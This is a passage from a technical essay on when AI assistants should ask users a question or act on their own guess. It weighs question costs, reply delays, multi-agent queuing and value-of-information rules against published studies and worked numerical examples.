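Measuring only lost time can understate what a question costs the user. *The Cost of Interrupted Work: More Speed and Stress* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) links interruptions to both faster work and more stress. If people make up for an interruption by working faster, they may lose little or no time even though the work has become more stressful.

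These studies don't measure the cost of a question from a present-day agent, so that figure has to come from another source. Horvitz and Apacible asked about alerts and phone calls, which may have nothing to do with the user's work. An agent's question concerns a task the user has handed over, so the user may welcome it. But the user may have to check a document before answering, whereas they can dismiss an alert at a glance. Someone supervising several agents also has to remember which task each question belongs to. Still, the studies give good reason to include the cost of returning to work and to expect it to vary.

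### Choosing a figure or asking for one

The easiest option is to choose a constant, as Horvitz did with LookOut's default utilities. A designer who times colleagues answering test questions will probably get too low a figure for most users, because the colleagues are waiting for the question and have nothing to return to. In the example above, this designer would measure 15 seconds and miss the 45 seconds that the person sorting email needs afterwards.

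Asking users to name a price accounts for the differences between them, but nobody actually pays that price. People with more money may also name a higher price for the same minute, so the developer has to convert dollars to minutes separately for each user. The workers in Horvitz and Apacible's study set their labels while watching a video, when they were no longer absorbed in the work.

*BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that learns to predict the cost of interrupting users, based on their computer activity, meetings and location. During a training phase, it occasionally interrupts their work to ask how interruptible they feel. Users are probably least likely to reply when they are busiest, so the answers may leave out the moments when a question is most disruptive.

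A user could also state a threshold, such as "ask me if you're less than 90% sure". If an error costs 20 minutes, this threshold implies that a question costs 2 minutes. If an error costs 200 minutes, the same threshold implies that a question costs 20 minutes, which the user almost certainly didn't mean. A stated threshold is therefore reliable only across tasks with similar error costs.

### Describing the user in the prompt

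With a language model, a developer can describe the user in words and leave the model to decide how much a question costs. Pu and colleagues tested this on tasks from which they had removed information. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 such tasks, three times each, and added one of three notes to its instructions:

- Supervisor: the user is sitting with the agent in a live session, waiting to answer questions. The agent should not guess.
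- Available colleague: the user is working on something else but can answer. The agent should ask if it lacks information it needs.
- Busy executive: the user has other high-stakes work. The agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise get something factually wrong, and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

When it could not ask questions, the agent reached an average of 39.3% of each task's progress checkpoints. The table shows how many percentage points it gained when it could ask, and that gain divided by the total number of questions.

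| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in checkpoint score | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Available colleague | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor, and each question to the executive gained more. It also took into account how important the missing information was. It asked the supervisor 0.99 questions per run on tasks where earlier agents had always failed without the missing information, and it asked the executive 0.22 per run on tasks where earlier agents could reliably work that information out.

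The agent asked the colleague 117 more questions than it asked the executive and gained 7.1 more points. That is about 0.06 points per extra question, less than half the average of 0.13 for the executive. An ask-or-act rule decides whether to ask one more question, so the gain per extra question is more relevant than the average gain.

The experiment doesn't show that the model can estimate the cost of a question from a description, because each note also told the agent when to ask, and the agent may have just followed that instruction. To find out, a developer would have to test "the user is very busy with other high-stakes tasks" without the sentence about when to interrupt. A language model played the user, so no question took anyone's time, and only the description of the user changed. Pu and colleagues say they did not quantify the cost of interaction and leave that to future work.

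Other models may respond differently to the same description. Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked the user for help in 97% of runs on these tasks without a description, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. A description also goes out of date quickly if the user's situation changes every minute and a half, as it did for the office worker in 2003.

### What silence means

An assistant can also estimate how much a question disrupts the user by timing what the user does. The time between opening a question and replying covers reading, deciding and answering. The time between replying and typing again in their previous document covers part of getting back to work. But the assistant can only time the questions that users answer, so a user who ignores questions when busy will look easier to interrupt than they are.

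A user who doesn't answer a question may be away, annoyed, or happy for the assistant to go ahead. Suppose a user is away 20% of the time and at their desk the other 80%, made up of 10% when questions annoy them and 70% when they are happy to let the assistant decide. The chance that they leave a question unanswered for ten minutes is 95% when away, 60% when annoyed and 10% when happy to let the assistant decide. After ten minutes of silence, there is a 59% chance that the user is away, a 19% chance that they are annoyed and a 22% chance that they are happy to let the assistant decide.

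If the assistant can see that the user is typing in another program, it knows the user isn't away. There is then a 46% chance that the silence means annoyance and a 54% chance that it means consent, so the assistant still has little idea which it is.

Each explanation for a user's silence should change a different input to the rule. Annoyance raises the question cost, absence lowers the estimate of the user's availability, and consent raises the assistant's confidence in its guess. An assistant that treats every silence as annoyance will keep raising its question cost, which lowers the confidence it needs to act without asking. If the user was away, it will take more risks when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

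### A cost based on what the agent asks

Zhang and colleagues measured the questions themselves. Their user-attention cost charges every message that asks the user for something optional, and charges more if the message is hard to read or not worth sending:

cost of a message = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives each message a readability score from 0 to 20 and a value score from 0 to 10. Readability covers whether the message has a clear purpose, asks one thing, is easy to answer, says exactly what the user should do, and is short. A message gets a high value score only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. The model's input includes what came before the message but not the reply.

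A message with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. An equally readable message asking for an email address that was already in the address book might have a value of 0, and it would then cost 2.2 units.

To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues asked two professional annotators which conversation in each of 120 pairs was more tiring overall, and which had the more burdensome questions. The annotators could also answer "same". In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions and were similar in length. The annotators picked the one with the higher user-attention cost as more tiring in 75% of the answers that weren't ties, with a 95% interval of 64.5% to 84.9%.

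Most of this agreement came from the value score, which alone matched 73.6% of the answers, compared with 57.3% for readability and 56.7% for question word count. The pairs differed much more in value than in readability, so the study provides little evidence about how much readability matters.

In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions than the other. The annotators found its questions more burdensome in 90.8% of answers, but found the whole conversation more tiring in only 62.5%. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to how tiring a conversation is.

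The annotators read conversations produced by other people's software. Nobody interrupted them, so the study can't measure the cost of returning to work after a question. Zhang and colleagues also chose only pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions and differed in cost by at least 0.5 units, which makes agreement more likely than for pairs with almost equal costs. The result supports the ranking of conversations, but doesn't show that a 2-unit question is twice as bad as a 1-unit question.

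The measure also leaves out messages that company policy requires, such as identity checks, though these take time to read and answer too. When agents could ask freely, users received an average of 3.4 required messages per session, more than the 2.8 messages that the measure counts.

A developer shouldn't use the whole user-attention cost as the question cost in an ask-or-act rule. The rule already compares the question cost with the value of the answer, so adding a penalty for low-value questions would count the low value twice. Some penalty may still be justified because pointless questions seem to tire people more, but the study doesn't separate that annoyance from the missing benefit.

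### The break-even price of attention

A developer who doesn't know what a user's attention is worth can calculate the price at which two ways of asking are equally good. Zhang and colleagues define a user's overall benefit as the task reward minus a price times the user-attention cost. Two policies are equally good when

break-even price = difference in reward / difference in user-attention cost

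Users who put a higher price on their attention are better off with the policy that asks less.

In customer-service and shopping tasks, agents that could ask freely earned an average reward of 49.4 points out of 100 at a cost of 4.42 units. Agents limited to three questions earned 46.6 points at a cost of 2.84 units. The limit reduced the reward by 2.8 points and the cost by 1.58 units, so the two approaches break even if one unit of cost is worth about 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.4.

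To compare this with the time a question takes, suppose the user loses 20 minutes when a task fails and proportionally less when it partly fails. Each point of reward is then worth 0.2 minutes. The limit removed 0.94 messages per session, so each removed message had been adding about 3 points, or 0.6 minutes. A user who was waiting for the agent, at 0.25 minutes per question, would be better off without the limit, while the user sorting email and the user writing a report would be better off with it. If the user lost 200 minutes when a task failed, the break-even point would be 6 minutes per question, and all three would be better off without the limit.

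The same arithmetic gives a higher figure for Pu and colleagues' tasks. The agent asked the supervisor 0.47 more questions per run than it asked the executive and gained 8.9 more points, or about 19 points per extra question. At 0.2 minutes per point, asking more is worthwhile if a question takes less than about 3.8 minutes of the user's time. Questions probably helped more there because Pu and colleagues had removed information from every task.

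The break-even price also depends on the model. For GPT-6 Astra, the three-question limit lost 0.1 points and saved 0.39 units, or about 0.3 points per unit. For GPT-5.4, it lost 3.9 points and saved 1.19 units, or about 3.3 points per unit. So a developer who switches models has to recalculate it, even if the users stay the same. The simulated users in these tests revealed their preferences only when asked, but a question would reveal less about users who say more at the start.

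A developer can use the break-even cost to judge how accurately to estimate what a question costs a particular user, but can't derive the estimate from it. If the break-even cost is 0.6 minutes, the decision is the same whether a question costs the user 2 minutes or 4, because both are above 0.6.

### One average for two users

Suppose an assistant works for two people. Ana usually waits for it to finish, so a question costs her 0.25 minutes. Ben is usually writing reports, so a question costs him 4 minutes. The developer uses the average, 2.125 minutes, for both. With an error cost of 20 minutes, the assistant's confidence threshold for acting without asking is about 0.89, but it should be 0.9875 for Ana and 0.80 for Ben.

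Each of the two users gives the assistant 100 bookings. For 50 of them, its guess has a 0.93 probability of being right, so acting has an expected loss of 1.4 minutes. For the other 50, the probability is 0.85 and the expected loss is 3 minutes. The assistant knows these probabilities exactly. For both users, it acts on the first 50 bookings and asks about the other 50.

| | Right choice at 0.93 | Right choice at 0.85 | Excess loss over 100 bookings |
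|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 0.25 minutes per question | Ask | Ask | 57.5 minutes |
| Ben, 4 minutes per question | Act | Act | 50 minutes |

Ana loses 1.15 minutes on each of the 50 bookings where the assistant should have asked, and Ben loses 1 minute on each of his 50 needless questions. If the developer surveys them, Ana will say the assistant asks too little and Ben will say it asks too much, so averaging their answers will make the setting look about right.

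No other single figure does better. If the assistant assumed a question cost below 1.4 minutes, it would ask about every booking, which is right for Ana but gives Ben an excess loss of 180 minutes. Above 3 minutes, it would never ask, which is right for Ben but gives Ana an excess loss of 195 minutes.

A rough estimate of what a question costs each user would remove the whole loss. Any estimate below 1.4 minutes leads to the right choices for Ana, and any estimate above 3 minutes leads to the right choices for Ben. The developer could get a rough estimate from one setting where users indicate whether they will be waiting for the assistant or working on something else, as long as users can change it when their plans change.

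## Estimating when the user will answer

The question cost leaves out the delay while the assistant waits for an answer, which can lose the user far more time. Suppose calendars are filling up, so each hour without an invitation adds 2 minutes to the user's work of finding a slot. The assistant is 90% confident that the user means the Dana in finance, so inviting her now has an expected loss of 2 minutes. A question takes 1 minute, and the assistant expects an answer in 15 minutes, which adds 0.5 minutes. The expected loss from asking seems to be 1.5 minutes, so the assistant asks.

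But the user has just boarded a flight and won't see the question for 8 hours. The user loses 16 minutes to the wait and 17 in total if the assistant asks, which is 15 more than if it acts. The assistant's other estimates were all correct.

If waiting costs w per hour and the expected wait is T hours, the agent should act when

p > 1 − (c + wT)/L.

With a 15-minute wait, the threshold is 0.925. With an 8-hour wait, it is 0.15.

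### Why an absent user is not a reason to act

A threshold of 0.15 means that an assistant should send an invitation even if it has an 80% chance of being wrong. That is correct if a mistake loses only 20 minutes, but the conclusion depends heavily on that figure. At a confidence of 0.50, acting has an expected loss of 10 minutes, and it becomes worse than waiting if a mistake actually loses more than 34 minutes. Acting is therefore the wrong choice if the 20-minute estimate is too low by more than a factor of 1.7. At a confidence of 0.90, the estimate would have to be too low by more than a factor of 8.5.

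The user's absence also raises the error cost. A user at their desk may notice the wrong invitation within minutes. During an 8-hour flight, the wrong Dana can accept it and read the attached figures, while the right Dana makes other plans for Thursday. A developer who measured the error cost on mistakes that users quickly corrected will underestimate it for users who are away. If the true error cost is 200 minutes, acting at a confidence of 0.90 has an expected loss of 20 minutes, so asking is better even if the answer takes 8 hours.

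Besides guessing or waiting, the assistant could put a provisional hold in both Danas' calendars, to stop the delay doing further harm, and then ask the user. It could also ask a colleague who helped organise the last budget review. The table assumes that clearing up the unneeded hold takes half a minute, and that the colleague replies in 30 minutes, spends 1 minute on the question and is right 95% of the time. The assistant's confidence is 0.90, and the user is away for 8 hours.

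| Option | Expected loss if an error costs 20 minutes | Expected loss if an error costs 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the Dana in finance now | 2 | 20 |
| Ask the user and wait | 17 | 17 |
| Hold a slot with both Danas, then ask the user | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask a colleague | 3 | 12 |

The hold is the best option in both columns, and its expected loss doesn't depend on the error cost. But it has to be reversible. If the calendar entry reveals something confidential about the budget, deleting it later won't undo the harm. The assistant also needs permission to place holds and to discuss the meeting with a colleague.

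While it waits, the assistant can do work that doesn't depend on which Dana the user meant, such as finding a room. It can also look for the answer itself. If the attendee list of the last review raises its confidence to 0.99, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 minutes, or 2 minutes if an error loses the user 200 minutes. The assistant can then send the invitation and withdraw the question, so the user doesn't spend a minute on it after landing.

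### Assistants that acted after five minutes

Electric Elves, a project at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, gave members of a research group software assistants called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered their users for presentations and ordered lunch. An early version learned from its user's choices which action to take and whether to confirm it first. Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000), in *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, tried it with five people for two weeks. One user, whose assistant stopped making errors after about ten meetings, gave it full autonomy, while another, whose assistant kept making errors, gave it none.

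Longer use exposed problems with absent users, which Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. At first, a Friday that had asked a question waited indefinitely. Colleagues gathered in the meeting room and waited too, but no reply came. The developers then added a timeout: if the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted. (LookOut, by contrast, gave up and did nothing when a user ignored its question.) Performance improved, but four failures followed:

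- A Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- A Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout forced it to choose.
- A Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- A Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had again generalised too far, and it acted because of a timeout.

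The timeout therefore contributed to two of the four failures. In both, the assistant acted on a poor guess only because nobody had replied.

Five minutes was also far too short for some questions. Users took about 5 minutes on average to answer at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Scerri and colleagues model replies as arriving at a constant average rate. Under that assumption, 37% of replies from a workstation, 92% of replies from a handheld and 99.8% of replies about presentations would arrive after a five-minute timeout. Friday would have treated almost every user still deciding about a presentation as absent.

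### When to stop waiting

A plan that could pass a decision back and forth between Friday and the user replaced the fixed timeout. For example, Friday could ask the user, delay the meeting to buy time, ask again and finally decide itself. Scerri and colleagues compute the value of such a plan from four inputs: how good each party's decision would be, when a reply is likely to come, how the harm from waiting grows, and the harm and benefit of a delay.

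For the two Danas, the expected loss of asking, waiting up to a time limit and then acting is

c + w × (average wait, capped at the limit) + (probability of no answer by the limit) × (1 − p)L.

The agent should stop waiting and decide itself once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of having the user decide. That benefit is (1 − p)L if the user is always right.

The expected cost of waiting longer depends on how likely it is that a silent user is away. Suppose the user is at their desk for 98% of questions and replies in 5 minutes on average, but is away for 8 hours for the other 2%. The average wait is 14.5 minutes, close to the assistant's original estimate. But after 30 minutes of silence, there is an 89% chance that the user is away, and the expected remaining wait is 6.7 hours, which would cost 13.4 minutes.

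If an error wastes 20 minutes, acting at that point has an expected loss of 2 minutes, so the assistant should stop waiting. A 30-minute limit lowers the average loss per question from 1.48 minutes to 1.23. If an error wastes 200 minutes, acting has an expected loss of 20 minutes, and the same limit raises the average loss to 1.63. A developer therefore can't choose a good timeout from reply times alone.

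Now suppose a second user's replies arrive at a constant rate, with an average wait of 15 minutes. However long the user has been silent, the expected remaining wait is still 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues show that if the harm from waiting also grows steadily, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely. So after half an hour of silence, an agent may need to make opposite choices for two users with nearly the same average reply time. The developer needs the whole distribution of reply times, including unanswered questions. If the log of the first user's replies left out everything that took over an hour, the average would be 5 minutes and the log would not show the user's absences.

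Postponing to give the user more time to reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. The extra time doesn't help if the user is very unlikely to reply, and isn't needed if they reply quickly. Each postponement also has its own downside, so one of 15 minutes is usually better than three of 5 minutes.

The deployed Fridays used a Markov decision process, a method that looks ahead through possible future situations to find the best action in each. It penalized wrong cancellations heavily and ruled out delaying the same meeting a fourth time. Users could add their own prohibitions. Some barred their Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others barred it from acting without asking in certain situations.

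Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four failures happened again. The evidence comes from the developers, who were also users, and they didn't run the old and new versions side by side. Still, the new version was in use through months of real absences.

When the expected reply time was long enough, the new Friday always acted instead of asking. The same inference can go wrong with the two Danas. It was safer for Friday because of the high penalty on cancellations and the users' prohibitions, which applied whether or not anyone was likely to reply. The switch from asking to acting was also fairly abrupt, so a small error in the expected reply time near that point could change many decisions.

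### Answers that arrive too late

The discussion so far has assumed that an answer is equally useful whenever it arrives, apart from a penalty that grows steadily with the wait. But an agent that keeps working while it waits may build on a wrong assumption, which makes the answer less useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this loss on 84 tasks with missing information. They gave agents the missing facts at fixed points, without waiting for them to ask. They set each point as a percentage of the number of steps the same model usually took with complete instructions.

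The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks come from MCP-Atlas and the coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. A missing goal means the task doesn't clearly describe what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't name a source of data. Each row covers 18 to 28 combinations of task and model.

| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given from the start |
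|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, coding tasks | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal early raised the success rate by 38 percentage points, but learning it halfway through raised it by only 4. If the user loses 20 minutes when a task fails, an answer saves an average of 7.6 minutes if it arrives early and 0.8 minutes if it arrives halfway through. A question that takes 1 minute is therefore worth asking only if the answer will arrive early. The agent should base an answer's value on when it is likely to arrive. If the user is away, that can be long after the agent asks.

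Late answers kept much more of their value on the coding tasks. Even at the 90% point, learning the goal raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that information given after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. On the tool tasks, the largest drop below the baseline in the table, from 0.33 to 0.25, is about two of 28 cases. The gain from input information about halfway through was only 3 points on these tasks, although Gulati and colleagues say such information keeps its value until then.

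The experiment also shows that "continue working while you wait" is good advice only for work that doesn't depend on the answer. On the tool tasks, 38% of the steps before the 10% point didn't appear in the run with complete instructions, and this rose to 53% by the 90% point. Some of those steps were useful exploration, so the figures are upper limits on wasted work.

Agents that could choose when to ask often asked late. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The simulated user replied immediately, whereas a real user would take time to reply, so the answers would arrive even later.

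### Several agents waiting for one person

A user can be at their desk and still be unavailable to one agent because they are answering another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one user. Each agent has a task with one missing fact and possibly some work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, the agent can search for the fact in existing records or do some of the other work.

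An agent can also submit a question, which stays open while it searches or works. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws its question. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, notifications and answers.

An agent that has finished its other work and has a question open should keep searching while the person is unavailable if

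(chance that the next search succeeds) × (cost of an answer + delay cost per period / availability) > cost of a search.

Dividing by the availability accounts for the expected wait, because a person available in half the periods takes two periods to reply on average. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. In an example with an availability of 0.5, the agent should stop searching after five failures. If the availability is 0.1 and everything else is the same, it should stop after seven.

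Having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. In another example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. If it has one unit of other work, it should ask immediately and do that work while the person answers. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75, but the total cost is lower than if the agent searched first. Counting questions is therefore a poor way to judge how well agents use a person's time.

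Wang and colleagues prove with an example that no ranking is always optimal if each agent computes a priority for its own question and the person answers the highest one first. In their example, the person is always available, and while they answer one question, the other agents can each search once, but a second search would be pointless.

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
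|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

With only A and B, answering A first has a total expected cost of 6.10, slightly lower than the 6.135 for answering B first. Adding C reverses the order, with expected costs of 7.65 for answering A first and 7.36 for answering B first. If the person answers A first, B's search will probably fail, so B and C will both still need answers. If the person answers B first, A's search will probably succeed, leaving only C. A priority computed separately for each task can't produce both orders, because nothing about A or B has changed.

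Such reversals are rare. In nearly 4,000 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2% of cases and changed the best decision in only 0.8%. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough for a few agents.

Wang and colleagues' own method adds up the cost each task would have if it were the only one that needed the person, then adds an extra cost for each pair of tasks that need the same person. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the lowest possible. Its cost was on average 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

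Coordination between the agents accounts for little of that saving. The method's cost was only 1.1% lower than when each agent planned as if it had the person to itself, so most of the gain over the simple rules comes from weighing a search against a question. With 48 tasks, the saving from coordination grew to 12%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method with language-model agents on purchasing tasks, using a script in place of the person. Coordination saved 11% over separate planning when the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. In the other three settings, the average savings were between 0% and 2.5%. The measured savings are imprecise because each setting had only ten sets of tasks, though the model predicts a similar figure of 9.4% for the first setting.

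### What happens when the availability estimate is wrong

The method assumes the person's availability is known. Wang and colleagues tested wrong availability values on 144 of the four-task cases. The table shows how far the resulting cost exceeded the lowest possible cost.

| Availability used | Coordinated planning, average | Coordinated planning, worst case | Separate planning, average | Separate planning, worst case |
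|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10% | 1.76% | 1.51% | 14.19% |
| 0.2 too low | 0.74% | 10.26% | 0.53% | 5.79% |
| 0.2 too high | 0.17% | 1.76% | 2.27% | 18.33% |

For coordinated planning, underestimating availability seems much worse than overestimating it, but the test didn't compare the two errors equally. The true availability was 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the estimate couldn't exceed 1, so a third of the supposed overestimates were correct. The two errors also changed the expected wait by different amounts. At a true availability of 0.25, the expected wait is 4 periods. The high estimate of 0.45 reduces this figure to 2.2, while the low estimate of 0.1, the minimum the test allowed, raises it to 10.

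Agents that planned separately did better when they underestimated the person's availability, probably because two errors cancelled out. Agents that ignore one another ask too often, and believing that the person is rarely available makes them search more instead.

These results don't apply directly to an ask-or-act rule, because the agents in the model never act on a guess. If they underestimate the person's availability, they search too much and finish late, but they make no silent errors. An assistant that can guess may lose much more. Suppose its confidence is 0.50 and it expects the user to be away for 8 hours, but the user would answer in 15 minutes. It acts, with an expected loss of 10 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for asking. The excess loss is 8.5 minutes, or 98.5 minutes if the assistant also estimated the error cost at 20 minutes when it was really 200.

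If only the estimated wait is wrong, the excess loss can't exceed the error in the waiting cost, by the same argument as for the question cost. Mistaking 15 minutes for 8 hours, or the reverse, therefore loses at most 15.5 minutes. This limit doesn't hold if the estimated error cost is also wrong.

The model also treats the user's availability in each period as independent of the last, so a person who was unavailable a minute ago is as likely to be available now as one who has just replied. In reality, absences last for a while, as on the flight, and people often answer several questions in one sitting. Wang and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation and suggest that agents should have their questions ready when such a session starts.

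### Handing questions to other people

A user about to board may have time to answer only one question. The assistant should then ask the question that prevents the largest expected loss, which may not be the one it is least sure about. If it is 60% confident about one booking and a mistake would lose the user 20 minutes, the expected loss is 8 minutes. If it is 90% confident about another and a mistake would lose the user 200 minutes, the expected loss is 20 minutes, so it should ask about the second booking first.

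If other people can take the remaining questions, the assistant needs to know how reliable each person is and how many questions they can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for fraud alerts. One model estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. An optimiser then divides each batch of cases between the software and the analysts to minimise the total expected error cost, without exceeding any analyst's limit. The limits can change from day to day without retraining the models.

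Assigning cases one at a time can use up the best people on cases where they help less. Suppose two analysts can each take one case. The first has a 5% chance of error on either case, while the second has a 10% chance on case one and a 40% chance on case two. If case one arrives first and goes to the first analyst, the expected number of errors is 0.45. Swapping the cases reduces it to 0.15.

In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, so the tests don't show how real people perform when tired or near their limit.

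Alves and colleagues also warn against training a classifier together with the rule that decides when to defer, as Mozannar and Sontag do. Joint training lets the classifier do badly on the cases it will hand over, but it has to decide those cases itself if the experts are unavailable. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always replies may have the same weakness, because it rarely had to choose between two Danas on its own during training.

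## Choosing a rule that tolerates wrong estimates

A developer who can't get every estimate right can still choose a rule that does little harm when one of them is wrong. The main candidates are a fixed confidence threshold, a calculation of what each question is worth, a cutoff learned from past tasks, and limits that don't depend on the agent's confidence. These rules use different inputs, so an error that makes one rule fail may not affect another.

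### A fixed confidence threshold

With a fixed threshold, the agent acts when its confidence is above, say, 0.95 and asks when it is below, whatever the task. The agent doesn't have to estimate at run time how bad an error or a question would be for the user, but 0.95 is the right threshold only when an error is twenty times as bad as a question.

Suppose the assistant is 97% confident about a booking where an error would lose the user 200 minutes. It acts, with an expected loss of 6 minutes, although a 1-minute question would have been enough. If it is 90% confident about a booking where an error would lose 5 minutes, it asks, and the user spends a minute to avoid an expected loss of half a minute. Both confidence estimates are correct, so recalibration wouldn't help. A fixed threshold, like one the user states, works only for tasks with similar stakes.

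### Calculating what each question is worth

The value-of-information rule from Dong and colleagues takes the stakes into account, but it needs more from the model. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. The model gives a probability to each of the user's possible goals.
2. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, the model predicts how a user with each goal would answer. Together with the probabilities from the first step, this gives the chance of each answer.
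4. The program adds each possible answer to the conversation and has the model state its probabilities again.
5. The program uses these figures to compute each question's value of information, then subtracts the question cost.
6. The agent asks the question with the highest result if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

In one run of the diagnosis game, where a correct answer earns 10 points, each question cost 0.05. The third question, whether the patient had noticed changes in bowel movements, had a value of 2.15 before subtracting its cost.

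Made-up probabilities show how a value of that size can arise. Suppose the model gives irritable bowel syndrome a probability of 0.40, constipation 0.35 and appendicitis 0.25. Diagnosing now is worth 4 points on average. Suppose also that the answer to a question has a 70% chance of being "yes", which would raise the leading diagnosis to 0.55, and a 30% chance of being "no", which would raise a different diagnosis to 0.80. Waiting for the answer is then worth 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 8, or 6.25 points on average. That is 2.25 points more than diagnosing now, and asking subtracts 0.05, so the agent asks.

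After the ninth question, the model was wrongly 90% confident that the diagnosis was irritable bowel syndrome. A threshold of 0.90 would have stopped there. The value-of-information rule continued because another question was still worth 0.70, and it stopped at the thirteenth, when that value had fallen to 0.04. In the animal game, which was worth only 1 point, the value-of-information rule stopped at the eighth question at 55% confidence, while the threshold would have continued to the seventeenth. Both would have guessed the animal correctly.

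### Where the calculation went wrong

Dong and colleagues also varied the question cost. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and diagnosis games. The alternative in each row is the best setting they tried at that cost, so it has the advantage of being chosen after the results were known.

| Question cost | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | Setting of the alternative |
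|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never ask |

The untuned rule did best when the penalty for asking was low. At a penalty of 0.10, it did worse than a tuned threshold, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking.

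The result at 0.20 suggests that the model overvalued its questions, though the experiment didn't test this. If the estimates were correct, each question would gain more on average than it cost, so the rule could not do worse on average than never asking. The experimenters set the question cost, so unless the score is due to chance, the error must be in the estimated value of the answers. The result at 0.10 is weaker evidence, because the rule looks only one question ahead and a tuned threshold could beat it for that reason alone.

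The paper's appendix points the same way. With a question cost of 0.05, Gemini asked an average of 4.2 questions per animal game, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 15%. That gained 0.14 points and cost 0.21. In the diagnosis task, about seven questions raised accuracy from 6% to 50%, gaining 4.4 points for 0.35. So the questions that weren't worth asking were in the game with low stakes, where even a small overestimate can exceed the true value. (The appendix gives the rule a total of 4.05 at this cost, compared with 5.01 in the table above, and gives never asking 0.70 instead of 0. Scores from the two tables therefore can't be mixed.)

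The overvaluation could arise in at least two ways. One is that the model generates new probabilities after each imagined answer, and nothing makes them consistent with its initial ones. In the animal dialogue, the first question had a value of 0.26 at a stated confidence of 5%. Consistent probabilities could not produce that value. After a yes-or-no question, the agent would have one best guess for "yes" and one for "no". If no animal has more than a 5% chance, those two guesses together would be right at most 10% of the time, so the question's value would be at most 0.05. The stated confidence may have come from a separate prompt, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large.

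Second, the rule picks the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.04, and the model's estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest estimate will average about 0.075. If the cost of asking is 0.05, the agent will usually ask, although no question is worth that much.

Poor calibration of the current guess is a less likely explanation. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated in the animal game and worse in diagnosis, yet Gemini's animal questions were the ones that lost points. The rule also requires the model to predict correctly how an answer will change its probabilities, which ordinary calibration tests don't measure.

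### Rewarding information alone

Some methods ignore the stakes and reward any question whose answer makes the user's goal clearer. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to decide after each of an agent's tool calls whether to ask the user something. During training, the reward for a question was the amount its answer raised the model's log probability of the user's true goal, and the reward for not asking was zero.

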